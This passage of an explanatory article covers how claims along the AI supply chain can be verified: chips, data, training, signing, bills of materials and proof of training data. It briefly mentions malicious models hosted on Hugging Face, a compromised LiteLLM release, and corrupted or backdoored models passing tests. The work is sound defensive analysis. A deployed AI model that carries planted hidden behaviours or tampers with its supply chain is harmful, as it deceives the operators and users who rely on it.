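# The AI supply chain and where it can be verified

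## What are the stages of an AI supply chain, and what does it mean to verify one?

An AI supply chain is the set of parties, components and steps that together produce and run an AI system. A chatbot may depend on one company's chips, text from millions of websites, a model trained by a second company and modified by a third, and a data centre owned by a fourth. In early machine learning, a single organisation, often a single researcher, collected the data, trained the model and tested it. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen et al., 2025) describes how this work came to be divided among more parties. Shared datasets and paid labelling services came first, and then developers began adapting existing models instead of training new ones. After 2022, general-purpose models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini gave businesses a ready-made base to build on.

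Specialisation makes AI cheaper to build, but it also means that each party relies on what others say about work it did not see. Verification means checking a specific claim against evidence that does not rest on the claimant's word. The evidence that exists, and who holds it, varies between stages of the chain.

### The six stages

A hospital might want a chatbot to answer nurses' questions about drug doses and discharge rules. In an ordinary arrangement, a medical-software vendor could build it from an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) for anyone to download, and a cloud firm could run it on its servers. Hopkins and colleagues give a similar example, an app that summarises doctors' visits, and count at least four contributors: the developer of the base model, the app company that adapts it, and two unrelated hospitals that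 supply data.

The chain begins with chips and data centres. Chip firms design the processors, specialised factories make them, and cloud firms and large AI developers install them by the thousand. Few firms can design or make these processors. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) reports, citing earlier work, that Nvidia, a chip designer with few real alternatives, relies on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company for production. This stage turns designs, materials and electricity into computing capacity. The hospital's chatbot needs that capacity first in the developer's data centre, for training, and then in the cloud firm's, for answering questions.

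Data collection and curation supplies the material that a model learns from. Writers, photographers and programmers produce the original works, mostly without thinking of machine learning. Dataset builders then gather the works, usually by copying them from the web, and filter out what they do not want. The dataset builder and the model's trainer may be different organisations. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) gives the example of LAION, a non-profit whose datasets were used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION distributed captions and web addresses, so the trainer had to download the pictures itself. This stage produces a dataset, which is one kind of artifact. An artifact is a stored product of one stage that another stage uses. The chatbot depends on two datasets, an enormous one used to train the base model and a small one that the vendor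 assembles from the hospital's notes and drug guidelines.

Pretraining, the first large training run, turns the big dataset into a base model. The developer chooses the data, the model's architecture, a training algorithm and a random starting value, then runs the computation for weeks or months. Staff watch test scores during the run and may pause to change the data or the algorithm, so a real run seldom follows one fixed recipe. According to Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), took three and a half months on 384 chips and an estimated 2 to 5 million dollars of computing. That is small by later standards; by early 2025, frontier development was approaching hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

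Fine-tuning trains existing weights further on a smaller, more targeted dataset, producing a changed model. The term here includes the reinforcement learning that developers use after pretraining to shape a model's behaviour. Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune them, and someone else can fine-tune the result, so a model is "base" or "fine-tuned" only in relation to another model. In the example, the vendor downloads the open weights and trains them further on the hospital's material.

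Before releasing a model, the developer's staff test what it can do and how it fails, sometimes with outside help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before deployment and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This stage takes in a finished model and produces test results and a decision to publish the weights, offer the model only as a hosted service, or hold it back. Publishing the weights is close to irreversible. Meta at first gave its Llama weights only to people who asked for them, and somebody soon leaked them on the website 4chan. The hospital's vendor also makes a release decision, with a far smaller testing budget.

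The last stage is deployment and use. The cloud firm loads the weights onto its servers, and the vendor adds standing instructions, input and output filters, and perhaps a searchable store of hospital guidelines that it can update without changing the model. Nurses send questions to the system, which returns answers and produces usage logs. Running the trained model to produce outputs is called inference. This stage also brings in a great deal of ordinary software. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) assembled a reference system from 48 open-source projects and found that it pulled in more than 11,000 further packages.

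Those logs often travel back to the data stage. Cesarano and Monperrus list requests, outputs, user ratings and abandoned sessions among the records that operators feed into later training. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025, and concludes that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. The study covers consumer chatbots, and a hospital's business contract may set other terms. Logged conversations with one company's model can also be used to train another developer's model. LMSYS Org made Vicuna by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on ShareGPT, a crowd-sourced collection of people's conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT.

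### Why six

Published accounts divide the chain differently because they have different purposes. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann write about copyright and need to know who copied what. Their chain has eight stages: the creation of expressive works, their conversion into data, dataset collection and curation, pretraining, fine-tuning, deployment, generation, and alignment (further adjusting a model towards the behaviour its makers want). It has no separate stage for chips. Cesarano and Monperrus study software dependencies and use four layers: data acquisition; model training; integration and inference; and the infrastructure software that the other three share. Sheh and Geappen want organisations to be able to list their suppliers, and divide the chain into data, models, programs and infrastructure.

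A boundary between stages is useful for verification when control passes to a different party or the kind of evidence changes. Chips need their own stage because they are physical objects that an inspector can count. Testing needs one because it produces many of the claims that regulators rely on. The novelist and the dataset builder can share a stage because, for both, a verifier needs to know what went into the dataset. Generation fits with deployment when the same operator controls both, and alignment fits with fine-tuning because both change the weights of an existing model.

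### What verification consists of

Every verification has a claim, a prover who makes it, a verifier who checks it, and evidence. Baker and colleagues take the words "prover" and "verifier" from computer security, and they allow the prover to be a company or an entire government. The claim has to be precise enough to be true or false. "The chatbot is safe" is too vague to verify, but "the chatbot's weights have not changed since 1 March" is specific enough. The evidence has to be something other than the prover's assurance. A signed letter from the vendor's chief executive would raise the stakes for the vendor and might help the hospital in court, but it would only restate the claim, so the hospital still couldn't check whether it was true.

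Verification is easy to confuse with evaluation, monitoring and auditing. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation behind it. If the vendor's engineers ask the chatbot a thousand dosing questions and count thirty wrong answers, they have evaluated it. The hospital verifies a claim about that evaluation when it establishes that the engineers tested the same chatbot its nurses now use and counted honestly. Monitoring is continued observation to catch changes that would make an earlier finding out of date, such as an overnight update to the model. An audit is broader than any of these and normally includes some verification and some evaluation. A qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and reports whether the information is accurate or the organisation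 meets a standard.

Verification also leaves others to penalise a prover who fails and to decide whether the rule was worth having. Baker and colleagues state explicitly that proof that a developer stayed under a limit on training operations would not show that the limit reduces danger. Similarly, the hospital could verify every promise in its contract and still own a chatbot that gives poor advice.

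Three verifiers might take an interest in the example, and they would want different things checked.

| Who checks | Claim | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | The model that answers nurses today is the version the hospital tested | Deployment and use |
| Hospital | The vendor built the chatbot on the base model it named | Fine-tuning |
| Hospital | The vendor fine-tuned only on records that the hospital approved | Fine-tuning |
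| Hospital | Nobody trains on the nurses' conversations | Deployment and use; data |
| Regulator | The developer reported the base model's training compute correctly | Pretraining |
| Regulator | The developer ran the safety tests it describes on the model it released, and disclosed all the results | Testing and release |
| Regulator | The base model's dataset contains no unlawfully obtained patient records | Data |
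| Foreign state | The developer's chips did the work it declared and nothing else of importance | Chips; pretraining |
| Foreign state | No undeclared data centre holds enough chips for another run of this size | Chips |

The foreign state cares about the base model and the cloud firm's chips, rather than discharge rules, because those chips could be used to train another model as easily as to answer nurses' questions. Baker and colleagues divide the state's problem into two parts: checking that declared uses of compute comply with the rules, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The three verifiers also differ in what they can demand. The hospital has a contract and can switch suppliers. A regulator can have legal powers to demand documents. A foreign state has whatever access a treaty grants, plus its intelligence services, and the other government may be helping to hide the violation.

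More than half of these claims are that something does not exist, such as other records, omitted test results or a hidden data centre. They are harder to check than the rest because a verifier can confirm that a document is genuine by examining it, but cannot confirm in the same way that there are no others. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem and treat it as the core difficulty of the most demanding audits.

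### Fingerprints for files

One simple tool, the hash function, recurs at almost every stage. It is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called its fingerprint. With the widely used SHA-256, the word "hello" gives a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba. Capitalising the first letter gives a string that begins 185f8db3 and has no visible resemblance to the old one. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and there is no known practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

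A hash commitment uses this property over time. Suppose the vendor publishes the fingerprint of the chatbot's weights on 1 March, the day the hospital begins its tests. In September an inspector receives the weights file and computes its fingerprint again. If the strings match, the file is the same down to the last digit. If they differ, something has changed, although the fingerprint gives no hint whether the change matters. The vendor has meanwhile revealed nothing about the weights themselves. (For a short or guessable file it would first add a long random number, since an outsider could otherwise hash one guess after another until a string matched.)

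A matching fingerprint cannot confirm that the vendor's file came from the approved records. With some ordinary software, an outsider can check where a program came from by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing fingerprints. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that this fails for trained models, because a second training run will not reproduce the weights bit for bit. A match also cannot confirm that the cloud firm's servers are running that file.

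### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, each of which counts as one FLOP. The usual estimate is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data, counting repeats. A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 comes from the mechanics of training. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter costs about twice as much, another 4N.

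Suppose the chatbot's base model has 70 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Then

C = 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Some laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Applying these laws requires a figure like this. The formula is an approximation that leaves out some of the extra computation long passages of text require, as well as failed runs and preliminary experiments. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N should count only the parameters used per token.

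A verifier can compare the estimate with the developer's hardware. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, an assumption made for illustration, the run takes about 182,000 chip-days, or 2,000 chips for three months. Baker and colleagues count thousands of high-end chips over several months as large-scale, so this run qualifies. A developer who reports the run but owned only 200 such chips at the time would have to explain the discrepancy. For the vendor's fine-tuning on 100 million tokens of hospital text, the same formula gives 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 150,000 times less and would take one chip about 29 hours. Counting the chips in a large data centre would not reveal it.

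### Six tests of a practical checkpoint

Baker and colleagues judged possible verification mechanisms by their effectiveness, false alarm rate, confidentiality, security, speed of setup and cost. Those criteria suit a comparison of tools, but comparing stages also requires considering how many parties work at each stage and whether a check there comes early enough to be useful. Six tests for comparing stages follow.

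1. Few parties to check. A handful of chip manufacturers is a manageable list. The people who have downloaded an open-weight model are not, and most of them are unknown to its developer.
2. Evidence an outsider can obtain. Some stages leave physical traces or public files. At others the only records sit on the prover's own computers, and the verifier sees them by permission or by legal order.
3. Resistance to faking. The test assumes a prover who is trying to deceive. Such a prover will pick the weakest point in the scheme, so Baker and colleagues treat a set of checks as roughly as strong as the one most likely to miss a violation.
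4. Protection of secrets. Verifiers may need to learn something about weights, patient records or state facilities without walking away with them. A prover who expects a leak will refuse the check, sometimes with good reason.
5. Timing before harm. A check on a planned training run can stop it. A check on published weights comes after anyone who wanted a copy could have taken one.
6. Cost. This includes equipment, inspectors' time and delay to the prover's work, and also the price of false alarms, which between rival states could be high.

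How much each test matters depends on who is checking. The hospital will care most about cost and whether it can get the evidence, because its budget is modest and its vendor probably has more to gain from keeping the contract than from an elaborate fraud. A rival state would pay a great deal for a check that is hard to fake, but would be unlikely to accept one that exposed its own data centres to espionage in return.

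## Why is the chain hard to trace, and how far do signatures and ingredient lists help?

The hospital's vendor knows which base model it downloaded and which cloud firm runs the finished chatbot. It probably does not know what text the base model's developer trained on, or who wrote most of the software that loads the weights. Tracing a component means finding everything that went into it and everything that people have since made from it. To do this, AI developers have borrowed signatures, build records and ingredient lists from ordinary software. All three work less well on trained models, partly because of the shape of the chain.

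### The chain as a graph

Hopkins and colleagues model the supply chain as a directed graph, a set of points connected by arrows. Each point represents a component, in their analysis either a model or a dataset, and each arrow runs from a component to something a developer made from it. A component's parents are the components with arrows leading directly to it, and its ancestors are its parents, their parents, and so on. The hospital's chatbot has two parents, the base model and the hospital's collection of notes and drug guidelines. The pretraining dataset is an ancestor but not a parent, because it contributed to the chatbot only through the base model.

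A developer normally knows the parents of its own component, sometimes knows the grandparents, and seldom sees further. Hopkins and colleagues call anything that happens among more distant ancestors a hidden interaction. Suppose the hospital copied its drug guidelines from a public website that the base model's developer had also scraped for pretraining. The vendor believes its chatbot's two parents are independent, but they share a source. If the vendor holds out some of the guidelines as test questions, the chatbot may answer them well because they were in its pretraining data, and the vendor will overestimate how good the chatbot is.

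Working backwards from the finished model is no easier. Hopkins and colleagues compare modular products to Lego bricks, which keep their shape when pulled apart, and AI models to a blended soup. Different histories can produce models that behave the same way, so behaviour alone is not enough to establish how a model was made. Control is also spread along the chain. An upstream developer can change its model in ways that no downstream adjustment can undo, so the vendor must accept the change or find another supplier. Hopkins and colleagues also find that explanations become less faithful as the chain grows longer and wider, which is a problem for regulators who want firms to explain automated decisions.

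When developers build many products on one component, a flaw in it can reach all of them. This sharing could also help a verifier, because one sound check on a base model would apply to every model derived from it, provided that later changes have not undone what the check established.

### Nearly three million models

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, offers the best public view of this graph. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of the 1.86 million models then on the site and linked models to the parents their uploaders had named. One of the resulting family trees starts from Granite 3.1, a language model by IBM, and has 147 members over five generations. Granite 3.1 has eighteen children, of which five are fine-tuned models and thirteen are quantised copies, which store the weights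 as less precise numbers so that the model will run on cheaper machines. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, have descendants, so the remaining 128 models all descend from those two.

Models further down such a tree tend to come with less information. About two thirds of the models on the site had a model card, the page on which a publisher describes a model's uses, data and limits. On average, a parent's card was roughly twice as long as its child's, and the cards of about 30 per cent of derivative models contained a phrase such as "automatically generated". Licences also change. Of some 320,000 parent-child pairs, 15 per cent had different licences, and most of these changes were from restrictive terms to looser ones. Google's Gemma licence limits what people may do with the model and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, but the most common replacements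 for it further down the tree contain no such terms. Laufer and colleagues think that some of these changes may breach the original licence. A vendor that reads only the licence on a fourth-generation model could therefore be relying on permission that the publisher had no right to give.

These trees contain only declared relationships. If an uploader leaves out a model's parent, the model appears to start a new family, although statistical tests on the weights can sometimes recover the link. The site is also much larger now. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) counted 2,942,466 public models, more than 1.1 million of which dated from 2025.

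Nearly all of this passes through Hugging Face, which *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) described as a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy when it hosted about 300,000 models. In September 2026 The Next Web reported that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying the company for $12.93 billion and had promised to leave the site open. The dominant supplier of AI chips would then also own the main site for distributing open models. A single hub is convenient for verification because its owner could require every uploader to sign files and name parent models. But verifiers would then depend on Nvidia, which sells chips to many of the developers whose models it would host and publishes models of its own.

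### The software around the model

Making and running models and datasets takes a great deal of software. To measure how much, Cesarano and Monperrus listed the jobs that an end-to-end AI system has to do, such as managing training runs or storing documents for search. With help from a language model, they proposed open-source projects for each job, and they kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI company's engineering blog, documented its use in production. The resulting reference stack has 48 projects. They picked one released version of each and used standard package managers to work out its direct and indirect dependencies.

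The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and including indirect ones brings the total to 11,508 packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages they depend on contain another 309 million, about 392 million in all. An operator who chose all 48 projects would run nearly four lines of code from these packages for each line from the projects. The researchers assembled the stack themselves rather than inventorying a real company's software, so the totals indicate little more than scale. They are too low in some respects, because the count omits indirect dependencies for C and C++ programs, as well as links that arise only when software runs, such as the use of chip drivers.

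Cesarano and Monperrus then name four properties that ordinary software supply chains largely have and AI supply chains lack: verifiability, versioning, observability and traceability.

A trained model is hard to verify because nobody can rebuild it bit for bit, as they can much ordinary software. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest checking the steps of the process separately. A verifier could use fingerprints to check the steps that should always give the same output, such as preparing data or converting a file, and would need some other assurance only for the training run.

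Versioning means that an operator can restore the whole system to an earlier working state. This is hard with an AI system because its parts depend on each other in ways that no package manager records. A search index, for example, works well only with the model that encoded its documents. If the hospital's vendor updates the encoding model and forgets to rebuild its index of discharge rules, the chatbot will keep answering, but from less relevant passages. The vendor has even less control over a hosted model, since the provider can replace it without notice.

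This is also an example of poor observability, meaning that it is hard to notice a change in behaviour and find its cause. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a system whose answers get worse over two weeks, during which its operators rebuild the index, tighten a filter and edit the standing instructions. Response times and error rates stay normal. Unless the system logs which version of each component produced each answer, the team cannot tell which change caused the decline, and may notice it only when users complain.

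A component is traceable if all its ancestors and descendants can be listed. Developers can merge several models into one, or train a small model to imitate a larger one, so a model may have many parents in different organisations. When researchers found illegal images in the LAION-5B dataset in 2023, there was no register of the models trained on it.

Better record-keeping would greatly improve versioning, observability and traceability, but firms often have no reason to keep the records and share them. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a data licence may forbid disclosure, training methods may be trade secrets, and a full account may expose a firm to lawsuits. Verifiability is harder to achieve because even perfect records would not make a large training run repeatable.

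### Sound parts and an unsound whole

Even if every supplier in the hospital's chain checked its own component honestly and well, the hospital still couldn't conclude that the chatbot works. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a company's mental health chatbot that receives a message from an employee who feels overwhelmed. The system fetches the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a separate service classifies all of this as a crisis. That classification triggers an intervention plan, and a language model bases its reply on the plan. The company ends up with a formal report about a passing moment of stress, even though each component may have done what its maker intended.

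Neumann and Singh invented the case and didn't measure how often such things happen, but their argument doesn't depend on the frequency. Testing the classifier by itself will not include the messages that another component sends it. The hospital's vendor might add a privacy filter that removes long numbers from nurses' questions, and the base model might respond to incomplete questions with a sensible guess. Both could pass their own tests and together produce a confident answer about the wrong dose. Someone has to test the assembled system, and test it again when a part changes.

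Even a single trained model is hard to inspect. An engineer can read a script and work out what it will do, but a weights file consists of billions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader individually. Hashing works as well on weights as on a script because it uses only the digits, but to learn how the model behaves, someone has to run it on a limited set of questions. Earlier research that Cesarano and Monperrus cite shows that a deliberately corrupted model can pass standard tests.

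### Signing a model

Model signing applies to weights the signing that software publishers already do for programs. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, backs a version built on Sigstore, an open-source signing system. The publisher computes a fingerprint of every file in the release, lists the fingerprints in a manifest and signs the manifest. *Sentry* (2025) describes the Sigstore format as a bundle that contains the signed statement, wrapped in an envelope, and whatever a recipient needs to check it, such as a public key or a chain of certificates. The downloader recomputes the fingerprints, compares them with the manifest, checks the signature and decides whether to trust the signer.

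A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular identity or key signed exactly these files, and that nobody has altered them since. It doesn't show how the publisher made the files, what the model does, or whether the publisher is honest.

It also leaves open whether the user is running the signed files at all. People who run open models on their own computers usually run quantised copies, often made by a third party. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of such copies in one popular format, GGUF, and found 198 with suitable files. None of the 198 contained enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion and get the same file, bit for bit. In up to 148 cases, an outsider could obtain the original weights and the calibration data (statistics that guide the rounding), and lacked only a record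 of the software environment the publisher used for the conversion. Nineteen model cards named the release of the conversion program, but none fully described how the publisher had built the program.

Part of this result follows from the format, which has no field for such details. Some conversions can still be repeated. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from four of the repositories and, using only the information on the model cards, succeeded with one. When they added two missing details, a compiler setting that affects rounding and the exact precision of each part of the model, seven of the eight matched on one common type of processor and five on another. In a separate test, switching off that rounding behaviour made the two processor types agree on all four kinds of file they tried, with no measurable loss of quality in the one kind they scored. When Liu and Tsai recomputed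 the calibration statistics from the published text, none of the 186 entries matched exactly, so a publisher would have to release the original statistics along with their fingerprint.

All four repositories belong to one publisher, so the success rate may not carry over to others. But the missing details are small and easy to disclose. Whoever makes a quantised copy could sign a short statement of its inputs and settings, and anyone could then repeat the conversion. Cesarano and Monperrus hoped to check this kind of step by fingerprint, and the trials suggest that this can work if publishers fix or record the environment. An exact match would show that the copy was converted faithfully from the original weights, but any defect already in those weights would carry over to the copy.

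### Recording how a model was made

A build record, or provenance attestation, describes how a file was made. With in-toto, an open framework, a software team produces a signed statement for each step of its pipeline. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) adds a set of increasing assurance levels. A valid record proves that a named system attested to making the file by the listed steps, but not that the system was free from tampering.

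Anyone who doubts that a piece of ordinary software matches its source code can often check by rebuilding it. Liu and Tsai note that automatic tests can reproduce more than 96 per cent of the packages in one release of Debian, a widely used version of Linux. Nobody can check a training run this way. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that SLSA and in-toto only shift trust from the file to whoever signs the record. An attacker who controlled the training cluster could obtain a valid record for a corrupted model. They add that both frameworks assume repeatable steps and a single parent, but training is not repeatable and merged models have more than one parent.

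Developers would also need to change how they work. According to Chuvakin's Google Cloud guidance note *Same same but also different* (2025), training often proceeds by improvised steps that nobody records in a central configuration, and tools for tracking dataset versions are less mature than those for code. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends that developers record each data source's version, origin, fingerprint, amount of text and any processing. It also recommends that they sign every checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, and verify it before the next stage begins. This should catch an intruder who swaps a file between two teams, but it offers much less protection against a developer that deliberately misdescribes its own data, because the developer can sign a false record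 as easily as a true one.

### Listing the ingredients

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of components. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standards for ordinary software, now cover AI as well. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes the extension of SPDX. An AI bill of materials can list the base model, the datasets, the licence, known limitations and links to source code.

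Passing the standard's validity check shows only that an ingredient list's author filled in the form correctly. A signature also shows who made the claims. Neither reveals whether a dataset was left out, because the list has no blank entry where the dataset should be.

Even honest ingredient lists would have large gaps at present. Erfan and colleagues ran an automatic generator on the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads and scored the resulting lists for completeness. The average score was 54.31 out of 100 and the best was 68.7. Every list had a name and a version, but only 73 per cent included a licence, 39 per cent included datasets and just under 10 per cent included a safety risk assessment. Almost all contained a description, but only 211 of the descriptions were more than placeholder text.

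The scores depend heavily on the tool used to generate the lists. Several fields, including intended use, were empty in all 97,940 lists, which probably reflects the tool's limits at least as much as publishers' habits. Because the researchers generated the lists themselves, the study shows how complete such lists could be using public information, but it doesn't measure how many publishers issue them.

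The EU AI Act encourages component suppliers to document their products for the firms that build on them. *Compliance Cards* (Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to use that documentation. Each supplier would fill in a card for its own dataset or model, and a program would read all the cards and predict whether the combined system complies with the Act. This suits a chain in which no party knows everything. It could also save money, since the EU's impact assessment put the cost of reviewing documents for certain product-safety systems at 3,000 to 7,500 euros. The prediction would be only as accurate as the suppliers' answers, so a regulator could use it to find gaps and contradictions but would have to check the answers some other way.

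| Record | What a valid one proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model signature | This signer vouched for these exact files | How the signer made them, what the model does, whether the user runs these files |
| Build record | A named system attested to these inputs and steps | Whether that system was honest and intact |
| Bill of materials | The author listed these ingredients in the standard form; if signed, who the author is | Whether the list is true and complete |

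### Who uses them

There are few good counts of adoption. Nvidia signs the models in NGC, its own catalogue. A 2023 study cited by Cesarano and Monperrus found that records of origin on Hugging Face were widely incomplete and rarely signed. Liu and Tsai's result for GGUF repositories suggests that build records were not yet common by August 2026, at least for popular quantised models.

This is partly because many publishers found older signing tools, which required them to manage secret keys, hard to use. Sigstore instead ties a signature to an identity, such as an existing login. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports interviews with 17 experienced security practitioners about Sigstore. It found that Sigstore had eased the problems with keys, but that privacy concerns, organisational factors and the work of fitting it into existing systems still held back adoption.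 Seventeen interviews cannot show how common each obstacle is, but they suggest that better cryptography alone would not lead many more publishers to sign.

### Two incidents

In February 2024 security researchers disclosed that about a hundred models on Hugging Face contained hidden programs that ran on the computer of anyone who loaded the model. Signing would have helped only in part. A user who accepted files only from known publishers would have rejected models from strangers and noticed changes to a known publisher's files. But anyone can obtain an identity and validly sign a malicious model with it, and a build record or ingredient list from the same uploader would have deserved no more trust. Scanning uploads, or using a file format that can hold numbers but not programs, addresses this danger more directly.

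The LiteLLM compromise of early 2026 is a harder case, because users had good reason to trust the publisher. LiteLLM is an open-source library through which a program can call many companies' models. Attackers used a compromised piece of software in LiteLLM's automated build and publishing system to release a version that stole passwords and access keys from the machines that ran it. Cesarano and Monperrus state that the bad release had valid signatures because it came from the legitimate build system. If they are right, the release would have passed a signature check, which might have given users false confidence.

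This account of the incident is second-hand, citing a report by the security firm Wiz, and whether a build record would have helped depends on how the attackers published the release. If they used stolen credentials to publish from outside the usual build system, a user who insisted on a build record from that system would have found none and could have refused the release. Either way, because LiteLLM is ordinary software, an independent rebuild would have exposed the difference if the attackers left its public source code alone and its maintainers had made the build reproducible. A bill of materials would not have stopped the attack, but an operator with an accurate one could have quickly found which of its systems contained the bad version, a considerable help in a stack of 11,508 packages.

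### The hand-over checks against the six tests

The number of parties is a much smaller problem if Hugging Face sets the rules at upload than if the verifier has to deal with every publisher. Outsiders can easily get the evidence for open models, because publishers make these records to pass them on. If a developer hosts a closed model without releasing it, customers have no file to hash and have to trust the developer's records.

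How well a signature prevents faking depends on who is cheating. There is no known practical way to forge a sound signature, so signing works well against a stranger who alters a file on its way to the user. If the publisher lies about the contents, signing only identifies who is responsible. A fingerprint doesn't reveal a developer's secrets, but a full ingredient list may disclose what the developer wants to hide from competitors and litigants.

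A customer can check a file before loading it, but a regulator worried about what an open model can do gets the signature only when the developer publishes, which is too late to prevent the release. The strongest point in favour of these checks is that they need few resources. Signing adds a small computation to a release, and repeating a quantisation takes ordinary processors and no training run. Good documentation takes more staff time, mostly the supplier's.

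The hospital therefore has good reason to write these checks into its contract. It can ask for the developer's signature on the base model, a signed statement of every later conversion, and a list of components that the vendor must keep up to date. It would still have to run its own tests on the finished chatbot. A regulator could use the same records to decide whom to question and which internal documents to demand, and could penalise a firm whose signed claims turn out to be false. A state checking on a rival would learn very little from them, because a government that trains a model in secret does not have to sign it, list its components or upload it anywhere.

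## Can anyone verify what data a model was trained on?

A signed list of datasets only records what the developer says it used, so a verifier needs other evidence, and the kind depends on the claim. The hospital's vendor might claim that it trained the chatbot on the hospital's drug guidelines (a claim of use), that it did not train on any patient records outside the approved set (non-use), or that the guidelines were accurate enough to train on (fitness).

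The easiest claim to establish is that a model was trained on particular data, because one sound piece of evidence is enough. Checking whether the data was fit for its purpose depends mainly on access to it. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems call for training data that is "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that an auditor could judge representativeness only from the whole dataset or a large random sample. They add that representative data does not guarantee an unbiased model, and that a developer can sometimes correct for poor data during training.

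Non-use, the claim that a model was not trained on certain data, is the hardest to verify because the verifier has to account for everything that went into the model. A model may learn from a patient's record without ever reproducing it, so its failure to recite the record doesn't prove that the record was excluded. Reciting a passage doesn't prove use either. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models completed passages word for word even though the passages were not in their training data. It is also unclear what counts as use. A developer may have excluded a newspaper's website but collected the same articles from pages that quoted, paraphrased or translated them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists verifying non-use as a problem for future research.

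### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof of training data as a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights. A verifier could in principle repeat the whole training run, but a government that did this routinely would need as much computing as all the developers it audited. The paper proposes a method that requires less computing, for a verifier who is allowed to see the developer's secrets and will keep them confidential.

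Before training, the developer computes a fingerprint of every item in the dataset, adds a short number it chooses, and hashes the whole list to get a seed, the starting value for a random-number generator. The seed determines the model's initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document would produce a different seed and an unrelated order. This should stop a developer from finishing a run and then finding a more acceptable dataset that would have led to the same weights.

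During training, the developer saves checkpoints. Afterwards, it gives the verifier a transcript of the data, the training code and settings, and all the checkpoints. The verifier recomputes the seed and confirms that it produces the initial weights and the data order.

The verifier then tests whether each checkpoint came from the data listed before it. Language models briefly memorise what they have just trained on. Their loss, a measure of how badly they predict a text, is lower on recent training data than on similar text that the developer held out. Choi and colleagues define the memorisation of a text d at a checkpoint W as

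M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts at W − loss on d at W.

Suppose that at the seventh checkpoint the average loss is 3.20 on held-out texts and 3.10 on texts from the seventh segment of the training data. Memorisation is the difference, 0.10. If it is near zero at the sixth checkpoint and fades after the seventh, the transcript's order is plausible. Most of the experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. Memorisation peaked at the checkpoint immediately after each segment. The peak was clearer in a model with a billion parameters, but weaker near the end of training. Checkpoints that the researchers fabricated lacked this pattern, and the verifier needed to test only 1 per cent of the data to detect its absence.

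The verifier can also use these measurements to put an upper limit on how much of the declared data the developer skipped. The verifier records how much memorisation rose for each text during a segment, and finds the level that a tenth of held-out texts fall below. If the developer skipped the whole segment, about a tenth of the segment's texts should also fall below that level. If only 3 per cent do, the developer skipped at most about 30 per cent of the segment. In simulations, this test distinguished honest runs from runs that omitted as little as 5 per cent of a segment.

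If a segment looks suspicious, the verifier can repeat that part of the training and compare the results (re-execution). Without re-execution, the new tests use about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training. For the hospital's base model, which took 182,000 chip-days to train, that would be roughly 2,400 chip-days, or 26 chips running for three months.

The method's main weakness is undeclared data. A verifier cannot measure memorisation of texts it doesn't know about, so it has to find additions by other means, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that small ones would go undetected. Their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or a hidden behaviour planted with a little extra data. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, an important part of how developers make chatbots, because nobody knows the data in advance and so can't compute the seed. The method therefore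 provides fairly good evidence that a developer used particular data on a large scale, but poor evidence that it didn't use particular data.

### What researchers have built since

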